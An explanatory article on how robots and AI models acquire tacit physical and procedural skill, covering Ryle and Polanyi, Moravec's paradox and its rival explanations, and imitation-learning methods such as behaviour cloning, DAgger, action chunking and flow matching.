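# How AI systems learn physical and procedural skill from video, demonstrations, simulation and practice

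## What is tacit skill, and why is text not enough to teach it?

Tacit skill is the ability to do something that one cannot fully explain in words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, but folding a shirt, closing a wound and feeling whether a screw has caught its thread also require tacit skill. People learn such skills by watching, trying and correcting themselves, usually near someone who already has the skill.

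Much of the knowledge in the most capable AI systems comes from text. These systems can explain how to change a tyre, but getting a machine to change one is a separate problem. Researchers work on it by recording people controlling robots, training models on video of human hands, and having robots practise in simulation and on real hardware. Two twentieth-century philosophers described the gap between explaining a task and doing it, and their distinctions still help identify what the machines lack.

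### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing facts about it. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises and can recite them all, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about applying maxims would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle thought that observers extract rules from good practice, and that these rules help people who are still learning, like "banisters for toddlers". But he argued that a skill, unlike a fact, cannot be taught just by telling someone. It takes exercises, "corrected by criticisms and inspired by examples and precepts".

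Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, considered skill from the performer's point of view. His best-known sentence, from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the argument. A cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or a quite wrong idea, and still ride. He knows how to coordinate the muscular acts involved, but he is aware of them only through their result, and he rides worse if he attends to them one by one. Polanyi argues that a teacher can pass on a skill only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the lesson, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. He also allows that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. Tacit knowledge can therefore be measured, for example with a camera or a joint sensor, even though the person who has it cannot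 report it.

Philosophers still dispute Ryle's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's 2001 reply that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that someone can know such a fact and still be unable to swim, like a beginner whose instructor points to a swimmer and tells him that he could swim that way too. Defenders answer that a real swimmer knows the fact in a distinctively practical form, which one of them, Carlotta Pavese, models on a computer program that breaks a task down into operations the system can already perform. Critics find this practical form obscure, or suspect that it presupposes the know-how it is meant to explain. The dispute matters little for training machines, because both sides accept that the instructor's sentence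 is not enough to teach the beginner to swim.

### Why skills go missing from text

A skill may be absent from text for three reasons, which call for different remedies. Nobody may have written it down. Words may be too coarse to describe it, as they usually are for forces, timing and joint angles. Or the skill may exist only as a loop between sensing and acting, with no fixed content to write down.

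Even people whose job includes teaching often leave things out when they explain a procedure. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites earlier research finding that medical experts typically omit about 70% of the decisions a procedure requires when they describe it to novices. Better questioning recovers some of what is missing. Surgical experts described 22% more steps on average when interviewed with a structured method called cognitive task analysis than they did unprompted. Steps and decisions can be put into words, so a text-trained model could learn them if someone wrote them down.

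Coarse descriptions are harder to fix by asking for more detail. Polanyi remarks that almost any description of a person fits millions of other people, though an acquaintance would recognize the right one at a glance. The British police of his day had witnesses choose from a file of 550 facial features, but the resulting composite picture was still only one clue among several. Descriptions of movement are also coarse. "Grip it firmly" covers a wide range of forces, some of which would crush a paper cup. A writer could use newtons, degrees and milliseconds instead, but the text would then be a numerical recording of the movement, and hardly anyone writes those.

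Even a perfect recording may not be enough to teach a skill if the right movement at each moment depends on what the hand has just felt.

### Unscrewing a bottle cap

A written instruction for opening a bottle might read, "Hold the bottle with one hand, grip the cap with the other, turn it anticlockwise until it comes free, then lift it off." This is a good instruction because it specifies the objects, each hand's job, the direction, the order of the steps and when to stop. It leaves out where the fingers go and how hard they press. A hand can also turn only so far before it has to let go, move back and grip again without losing the bottle, but the instruction omits this because any human reader does it without thinking.

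A robot that opens jars needs the detail that written instructions leave out. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp2Twist*, built a system with two robot arms, each carrying a three-fingered hand. Its controller sends a new target to each of 38 joints twenty times a second, or 22,800 numbers over a thirty-second attempt. Faster control loops then push the joints towards those targets, 200 times a second in the hands and 1,000 times a second in the arms. At each step, the controller's input includes the last eight readings of the joints' positions, their commanded positions and the hands' positions in space, along with a camera-based estimate of the position and size of the jar and its lid. An earlier simulated version of the task, in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used 414 input numbers and 52 output numbers at every step.

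Xu and colleagues tried something close to writing the 22,800 numbers down. They took sequences of joint targets that had opened the jar in simulation and replayed them on the real robot, without letting the controller react to anything. Across six household containers with lids closed only lightly, replay worked in 18 of 60 attempts, while the same controller with its sensory input connected succeeded in 53 of 60. The replayed numbers were precise, but they fit a simulated jar that differed slightly from the real one. The camera's estimate of the jar's position was off by between two and three centimetres on average, and with an error that large, some correction along the way seems unavoidable.

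In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), control of two arms with plain two-finger grippers. The model received the task in words, plus camera images and the positions of the arms. It succeeded in 12 of 15 real trials on tasks that mainly require placing or aligning an object, such as nesting cups. It failed all three real trials with the bottle cap and all three in a matched simulation. The gripper reached the cap, then slipped or dropped it. The contrast fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find effortless is often hardest to build into a machine. But it does not show that missing know-how was the only cause of the failures. The arms had no force sensors, the model could set the gripper's width but not how hard it squeezed, and the study did not separate the model's decisions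 from the limits of its hardware. The comparison with the jar-opening system is also not a fair one, because that system had better hands and trained for that one job.

Adding more text does not obviously help. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra on 340 simulated trials drawn from 34 tasks, and it succeeded in 22.9% of them with no example to follow. Success fell to 17.9% when they added one successful performance of the same task as images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when they described that performance in text. The example always came from a different arrangement of the objects, so the model may have copied positions that no longer applied, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

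These limits are not fixed, and general-purpose models can already control a robot arm to some extent. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on real arms. The best model got a little under halfway through a task on average and seldom finished. The top score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, though four months is a short period for fitting a trend.

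### Policies, bodies and training

A *policy*, such as the jar-opening controller, is a function that turns what a robot senses into its next actions. It is usually a neural network. A policy controls a particular *embodiment*, a body with its own joints, hands, sensors and limits. Bodies differ partly in their *degrees of freedom*, the independent ways a joint or body can move. A two-finger gripper that only opens and closes has one degree of freedom. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), whose test tasks also include unscrewing a bottle cap, uses a robot with seven in each arm and 22 in each hand.

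The skill a task requires depends partly on the body, or embodiment, performing it. Yu and colleagues point out that a robot whose hand could turn a cap all the way round without regrasping would face a different, simpler problem. A recording from one body may therefore be of little direct use to another. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues treat the human as one more embodiment, whose movements need translating like any other's. *EgoDex* (2025), a large dataset of video from head-worn cameras, proposes the human hand as the common standard.

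A recording can be used directly for training if it has *action labels*, which record the movement the body made at each moment. Robot logs include these labels, but ordinary video does not. A video of someone removing a cap shows it coming off without recording the joint angles and forces involved.

Ryle's method of teaching know-how combines examples with corrected exercises, which roughly correspond to the two main ways of training a policy. In *imitation learning*, the policy trains on recorded performances until its actions match what the demonstrator did in the same situation. In *reinforcement learning*, it acts, receives a score, and adjusts so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation. Their scoring rule rewarded turning the lid in the opening direction, but only while one hand enclosed the jar, the other enclosed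 the lid and at least two fingers touched it. The rule didn't describe how to let go and take a new grip, so the policy had to discover this through practice. In one comparison, only one of five training runs discovered regripping under the original rule. All five did after the researchers added a stage that, among other changes, reduced the score lost by briefly lifting the fingers off the lid. The researchers never had to spell out the skill, but they did have to know enough about it to shape the score.

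Large policies are mostly trained in phases. *Pretraining* uses a large, varied dataset, and *post-training* then uses a small amount of data for one robot or one task. *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots, was pretrained on a mix of human video, synthetic data and robot recordings, then post-trained on one type of robot at a time. One part of the network processes the written instruction and camera images ten times a second, and another part turns its output into movement 120 times a second. The instruction helps specify the task, but the robot has to learn the details of how to move from other data.

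### Where the missing part can come from

Robot recordings are scarce, and nothing like the internet's store of text exists for them. Researchers draw on four sources, each with its own hole:

- Demonstrations, in which a person drives the robot directly (*teleoperation*), record images, joint readings and motor commands together, but every hour of data costs an hour of somebody's time on a working machine.
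- Video of people records hands and objects in enormous variety, but it lacks action labels and any measurement of force.
- Simulation can record every position and contact exactly, and in almost any quantity, but its physics is approximate: the simulated jars in *Grasp2Twist* had no screw threads, only a hinge with some drag.
- Practice on real machines records what the robot's own actions led to, failures included, but it cannot run faster than the clock and it breaks things, as Zhang and colleagues found when Astra's commands damaged their hardware and they halted the trials.

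Procedural skill at a computer has the same structure. Someone who reconciles invoices in an awkward accounting program looks at the screen, clicks, sees what changed and decides again. The manual gives the order of the menus but doesn't cover a dialogue box its author never saw. The policy maps screen images to clicks and keystrokes. A screen recording without a log of those inputs is video without action labels, and a test copy of the program can serve as a simulator. Some of the difficulties are smaller than in physical tasks, though. Nearly everyone uses the same embodiment, a pointer and a keyboard, and every action is easy to log. Most programs also wait for the next click, so a policy can take several seconds over each decision and still do the job.

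## What does Moravec's paradox say, and what explains it?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers did well early on at tasks people find hard, such as chess and algebra, while tasks a small child does without thinking, such as picking up a cup, have been very hard to automate. It is named after Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible.

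Moravec was describing the recent history of his own field, which he recounts in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). By 1965, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers, but the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, a desk-sized computer could play grandmaster chess if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

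Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that people are least aware of what their minds do best. Rodney Brooks, also of MIT, blamed early AI researchers for equating intelligence with whatever highly educated scientists found challenging, which excluded tasks like walking to the living room. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard. Minsky and Brooks explain why people misjudge how hard tasks are. Moravec and Pinker also predict which tasks will resist automation, and critics dispute those predictions.

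### Evolution

Moravec himself explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficiently organised for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought people were not very good at it. People don't notice how good they are at seeing and moving because everyone else is too.

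A skill's evolutionary age alone can't fully explain the paradox, as Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that doing the task better must have improved survival and reproduction. He also considers what evolution could have refined. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, far too few to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one, so it can only set the brain's general layout, its ways of learning and some instincts. On this account, a baby inherits a very good method for learning to pick up a cup but still has to learn the skill.

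In this version, long and strong selection leaves people with similar abilities, so a wide gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, suggests a skill that evolution has barely shaped. Erdil expects AI to automate those skills first. In December 2024 he predicted that software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science would be automated early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) extended the idea to about 19,000 tasks from a US government occupational database, adding scores for tacit knowledge, available data and the brain's advantage in algorithms. It rated management and science as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. But AI models did the scoring, and the main check was a correlation of 0.72 with earlier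 scores that also came partly from an AI model. The index is a detailed forecast and can't yet count as evidence for the theory behind it.

Evolution explains less well why robots are good at some movements and bad at others. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. The best robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Yet Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that picking up a Coke can is still very difficult. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, draws the same contrast between acrobatics and dexterity in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*. Animals ran long before any of them had hands, so if older skills were always harder to automate, running should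 have been harder than handling objects. But sprinting on a flat track is a small part of what legs do. When a robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Brooks warned in Scientific American against inferring general competence from one performance.

### Computing power

Moravec also thought that seeing and moving took far more computation than reasoning. His doctoral adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec tried to settle the question with an estimate based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He used the retina because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs already did comparable work.

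Moravec (1998) gives the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

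The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling up by volume gives an estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his earlier estimate in *Mind Children* was 10 trillion because he had scaled up by the number of neurons. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Both estimates assume that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina.

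Moravec's estimate has held up well as a hardware forecast. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the target to 100 trillion, lowered the price to $1,000 and gave a date of about 2030. Erdil's more recent estimate for the brain is between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations per second, which he compares to a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Moravec was about right on the date, but if that is the right comparison, he was too optimistic about the price, because an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars.

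His forecast for robots was much less accurate. In *The Universal Robot* he expected machines performing a billion operations per second, which he equated with about the brainpower of a reptile, to be cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. Computers that fast became common, but no such robots appeared. If a lack of computing power had been the only obstacle, they should have. Erdil makes a similar argument about training. By the age of thirty a brain has performed between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, and he judged that leading AI systems had already matched or passed that in 2024, with far more data. He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks.

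Computation still matters. The robotics company Generalist found that its smaller GEN-0 models stopped improving as it gave them more robot data, while the larger ones continued to learn.

### Missing data and growing errors

A third explanation is that the internet supplied free text but almost no record of how movements feel or which motor commands produce them. Physical Intelligence argues for this view in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company attributes the paradox to sparse data and says a machine can learn the physical skills that text leaves out if someone records enough examples.

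Unlike the evolutionary account, this explanation predicts that a task's evolutionary age should stop mattering once recordings of the task exist, and that recordings of many other tasks should reduce the number needed for a new one. The gap between running and grasping fits this reasonably well, since a legged robot can easily practise on simulated ground, while a hand must handle thousands of different objects.

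Physical tasks may also be hard because small errors grow. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), acting in the world involves continuous control in real time, noisy and partial sensing, physical consequences for mistakes and no way to reset. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show mathematically that a policy's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when it copies continuous actions, such as joint angles, but at most polynomially when it copies discrete choices, such as words or chess moves.

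The difference arises because a policy can copy a word exactly but not a joint angle. A slightly wrong angle leaves the hand somewhere the demonstrator's hand never was. The policy has no example for that position, so its next action is likely to be a little worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each step enlarges the error by 5%. After 200 steps, which take the jar-opening robot ten seconds at twenty commands a second, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to 1.7 metres.

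Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves, not only in unstable ones such as a pole balanced on a fingertip. Their proof uses two hypothetical machines, each with its own expert. The corrections that steady one machine would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which machine the learner has. Sending no commands would be safe, but it wouldn't copy the expert. In a simulation of such a system, it eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

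The theorem covers the worst case and policies of a simple form, so it doesn't mean that every robot copying a person will drift off course. Errors grew more slowly with a policy that samples from a range of possible actions, and more slowly still when that policy carried out four or eight actions before choosing again. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also limit the growth. If this explanation is right, errors should be worst on long tasks, and a robot should learn more from examples that cover many situations than from repeated examples of the same clean performance.

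AI models also fail at visual tasks that involve no movement, which neither motor data nor growing errors can explain. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine (about 11%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have appeared since the July test, but the result suggests that the perception gap Moravec saw had not closed by mid-2026, at least for pictures that require careful scanning.

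### Is the paradox a selection effect?

Some critics think there is little to explain. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that the pattern arises because people choose to talk about tasks that are easy for humans and hard for computers, or the reverse. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is, because nobody finds them interesting. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices, rarely come up because researchers make so little progress on them.

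Selecting tasks this way can create a pattern that doesn't exist in the full set. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard for people and machines. Across all 400, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But if we leave out the 200 that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

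Narayanan also says that nobody has tested the paradox and that it can't predict anything. His best example is computer vision, where object recognition was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved it in about 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book, but they needed graphics processors to become practical. Someone relying on the paradox in 2011 would have had no warning of this progress. Narayanan thinks people could be similarly complacent about robots.

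Researchers have run tests that bear on the paradox, though none of them drew a fair sample of all tasks. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) arranged its questions by the stage of childhood at which people acquire each ability. Models did significantly better on the later abilities than on the earlier ones, while people did well throughout. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports a similar reversal within vision, where models mastered "complex" tasks before they were competent at "simple" ones.

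Other results look less like a reversal. *CogToM* (2026), which tests whether models understand what other people see and think, compared their accuracy with how often two human experts agreed on the answers. For most kinds of question the two rose and fell together. The exceptions were questions on which the experts almost always agreed but the models scored only 30% to 80%, and those about perception were the worst. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) made the comparison for work at a computer, using the time a person would need as the measure of difficulty:

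| Time a person needs | Share of tasks that were hard for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Difficulty for people and for machines therefore rose together, the opposite of what Pinker's slogan implies. However, only 11.1% of the tasks in the shortest group were easy for the agents, which *OSWorld 2.0* attributes to the demands of perceiving and interacting with the screen. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that current models fail, so some of the selection Narayanan describes remains. A modest version of the paradox holds, because machines have unusual trouble with some perceptual tasks that people find obvious, but "hard for us, easy for them" is a poor general rule.

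Another explanation, from a reader of Narayanan's essay, is that chess and formal logic may suit computers because people invented them by stripping out the noise of the real world, then built computers on the same formal ideas. Narayanan suspects that feedback matters, since a chess program can find out at once whether it won, whereas nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. Both suggestions would make the important distinction one between tidy tasks and messy ones, which include much physical work.

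### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 chores that he thought robots could not yet do. The list turned out to be a useful test of these explanations. It has five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task, and the tasks include turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key and washing a greasy pan. The robot had to work autonomously, in a real-time video without cuts, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

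Holson chose the tasks to expose weaknesses in robots that learned from demonstrations. These robots usually had no force feedback at the wrist, no sense of touch, little control over individual fingers and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest tasks, and thought that hanging up a dress shirt might take three to ten years.

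Physical Intelligence published its attempt that December. The company started from π0.6, a *vision-language-action model*, which is a policy built on a pretrained image-and-text model and trained further to output robot actions. It then trained the model further for each chore, using under nine hours of new data for most of them and about eight for the sock. On average, the resulting policies succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of a task. They completed the gold tasks in three events: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing the pan. The dress shirt was impossible because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. The robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules forbade.

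Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary image-and-text model to do the chores, without the earlier robot training. The model never completed a chore, and on average got 9% of the way through.

That comparison favours the data explanation. The chores were equally old in evolutionary terms for both models, and errors had the same physical consequences for both. The model that had also trained on other robot tasks did better, as the data explanation predicts. The extra training also used more computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. The company tested its own system and didn't report how many attempts it made. Still, the success rate rose from zero to about half, and neither evolutionary age nor the growth of errors seems able to explain such a large change.

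The attempt also showed that an expert could not forecast progress well from the difficulty of a chore. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months, and Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* that he had wildly underestimated what cameras and simple grippers could do. He now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, but he used to say fifteen. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a harder second round, he still listed the shirt, the orange and a one-handed version of the key task as unclaimed. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, the Chinese firm Star Motion Era has since peeled the orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds.

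The contrast Moravec noticed was still striking. Physical Intelligence pointed out that language models could by then solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its own robots failed about half the time, even with hours of new data for each chore.

Evolution may explain why people need so much less practice than robots. Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and estimates that each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data. A person who can turn one sock inside out can do it with almost any sock. If Erdil is right, evolution gave people this ability to learn a great deal from a few examples. Robots lack it, but recording many more chores can make up for that.

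## How do robots learn from human demonstrations?

The most direct way to teach a robot a physical skill is to record a person teleoperating it through the task and train a policy to copy the recording. Nobody has to put the skill into words, which avoids the problem Ryle and Polanyi described. But a policy that copies each moment well can still fail at the task, and much of the engineering in this field addresses this.

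### Recording the operator

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a widely copied teleoperation rig that the team built for under $20,000. The operator moves two small *leader* arms by hand, and two larger *follower* arms match their joint angles. Tracking the operator's hands instead would require calculating which joint angles put the robot's grippers in the same place, and that calculation often fails when an arm is in an awkward position. The weight of the leader arms also helps by slowing the operator down and damping small tremors. Rubber bands carry part of that weight so that people can work for more than half an hour at a time.

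The follower arms are accurate only to within 5 to 8 millimetres. Operators still used them to thread cable ties, push memory modules into a motherboard and juggle a ping-pong ball, because they could watch the arms and correct errors as they went. A policy trained on these demonstrations has to learn to make such corrections too.

ALOHA records the arms' joint angles and images from four webcams, two of them on the robot's wrists, 50 times a second. The leader's angles, which show where the operator wanted the robot to go, serve as the action labels. The follower's angles show where the robot is. The difference matters most when the robot touches something. If the gripper closes on a plastic cup, the cup stops the follower's fingers, but the operator can keep squeezing the leader's handle. The follower's motors push harder as the gap between the leader's and follower's positions widens.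 So even without a force sensor, the leader's angles carry some information about force that the follower's angles alone would lack.

In *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025), the operators deliberately moved slowly during demonstrations to improve precision and data quality. Tiny variations in the joint angles still sometimes made the trained policy unstable, so the researchers halved the frame rate of the data to 25 frames a second. A policy that copies slow demonstrations also tends to be slow.

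### Training a policy to copy

*Behaviour cloning* is a standard form of imitation learning. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the objective as finding the policy π that maximises

Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ).

Here oₜ is what the robot sensed at moment t, aₜ is the action the operator took, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gives that action. The sum runs over every recorded moment, and training adjusts the network to make the operator's actions as probable as possible.

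This formula measures only how closely the robot imitates the operator in situations the operator encountered, not whether the robot completes the task. Skilled operators rarely fumble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

### Why copying drifts

Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step in situations from the demonstrations. The task has T steps, and each wrong action adds 1 to the total error. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, and every later action is also wrong.

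The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it then spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected cost of at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as εT² and credit it to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. They also point to problems in which the cost really does grow this fast.

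At ALOHA's rate of 50 commands a second, a ten-second task takes 500 steps (T = 500). If a policy errs once in 5,000 steps (ε = 0.0002) and each mistake affects only its own step, it will average 0.1 wrong steps per attempt. With worst-case drift, the average is about 25. Doubling the task to twenty seconds doubles the first average to 0.2 and quadruples the second to about 100.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task itself while the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation. These corrections go into the dataset, the learner retrains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The learner gradually gets examples of what to do in the situations that its own mistakes create.

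If the policy now errs with probability ε in the situations it causes, and each mistake adds at most u wrong steps when the expert takes over afterwards, the total added is at most uεT. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u = 5, and the bound is 0.5 wrong steps for the ten-second task and 1 for the twenty-second task. This comparison favors DAgger, because a low error rate is harder to reach on a messy mixture of situations than on clean demonstrations. If recovery is impossible, as when the robot has dropped an egg, u can be as large as T.

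Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. With behaviour cloning, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps the expert recorded, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations contained no examples of getting free.

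The εT² bound is based on scoring each action as either right or wrong, so it doesn't cover the exponential growth in error that Simchowitz and colleagues found can occur with continuous actions.

DAgger is also less convenient on a robot than in a game. Zhao and colleagues found that labelling the learner's mistakes with a teleoperation rig was slow and unnatural. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) offers a theoretical alternative, adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording so that the demonstrations include recoveries from the start. But Zhao and colleagues point out that when an error of a few millimetres can ruin the task, the noise may spoil the demonstration itself.

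### Predicting several actions at once

Zhao and colleagues instead had the policy predict a *chunk*, or a short sequence of future actions, from each observation. A 500-step task carried out in chunks of 50 requires ten decisions, which they expected to leave fewer opportunities for drift. Carrying out a whole chunk without new observations can make the robot jerk when it next gets one, so their policy predicts a new chunk at every step and averages the overlapping predictions. The arms learned to open a condiment cup and slot in a battery with 80–90% success from 50 demonstrations of each task, or about ten minutes of recording.

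Nearly every large robot policy since then has used chunks, but the original explanation for their success, that they reduce the number of decisions, appears to be incomplete. Lazzati and colleagues studied 90 simulated tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations, and found that the operator's action was easiest to predict from what the robot had sensed ten steps earlier, which they attribute to delays in how people act. On those tasks, a policy that chose a new action at every step, but based it on an old observation, did at least as well as one that carried out whole chunks. The policy using old observations made as many decisions as ordinary behaviour cloning, so fewer decisions could not explain its better performance.

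Delay alone was not enough in every setting. A policy that predicts chunks also learns to predict the same action from several points in the past. Lazzati and colleagues argue that this makes it more robust, much as averaging several models does. When they used such a policy to choose one action at a time with a randomly varying delay, it matched ordinary chunking in every simulated and real setting they tried.

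### Flow matching

Operators may do the same job in different ways, such as reaching round a cup on the left or on the right. A policy trained to predict a single action with the smallest average squared error would aim between the two and hit the cup. Many recent policies therefore generate actions by *flow matching*, which gradually turns random numbers into a plausible chunk of actions and can produce different chunks from different starting numbers.

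Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, used this method for an early version of the Physical Intelligence model that later attempted the Robot Olympics. Its chunks contain 50 actions, which last one second on a robot that receives 50 commands a second and longer on slower ones. For each training example, the method takes a chunk A from a demonstration and a list z of random numbers of the same size. It then picks a fraction τ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

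x = τA + (1 − τ)z.

When τ is 0 the blend is pure noise, and when τ is 1 it is the operator's actions. The network v receives the blend along with the robot's observation o, and training minimises

L = E‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − z)‖².

The term A − z is the direction from the noise to the demonstrated actions. The double bars and the exponent give the squared size of the network's error in predicting that direction, and E averages it over demonstrations, random numbers and values of τ. (Black and colleagues print the direction the other way round, as noise minus actions, but their procedure for generating actions only works with the sign given here.)

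To produce an action, the policy starts with new random numbers and adjusts them in ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the direction that the network predicts. Suppose the right value for one joint is 0.8 and the random starting value is −0.4. The correct direction is 1.2, so each step adds 0.12, and the value reaches 0.8 after ten steps.

With the cup, the network's first prediction may point somewhere between left and right. Once the numbers shift slightly to the left, demonstrations that went left become the more likely match, and later steps move them further that way. This may matter less in practice than the cup example suggests, because Lazzati and colleagues found that policies trained with *diffusion*, a close relative of flow matching, seldom produced clearly different alternatives.

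### Joining language to movement

π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA) built on PaliGemma, an open image-and-text model with 3 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. To do the flow matching, Black and colleagues added an "action expert" with another 300 million parameters, which had no previous training.

The combined network converts two or three camera images, the written command and the robot's joint angles into lists of numbers in a common format. The images and words pass through PaliGemma's parameters, while the joint angles and unfinished actions pass through the action expert's. The two parts exchange information through *attention*, the mechanism a transformer network uses to calculate how relevant its inputs are to each other. If the command is to pick up the napkin, the action expert can use PaliGemma's representation of the napkin in the image.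 The image-and-text part runs only once per chunk, while the much smaller action part runs ten times.

*GR00T N1*, NVIDIA's humanoid model, keeps its image-and-text model and its action module more separate. The action module reads from the middle layers of the image-and-text model, which was faster and more successful than reading from the final layer. GR00T N1 also has small input and output networks for each type of robot, since their joints differ. π0 handles those differences more crudely, by giving every robot a list of 18 action numbers, enough for the largest robot, and filling the unused places with zeros.

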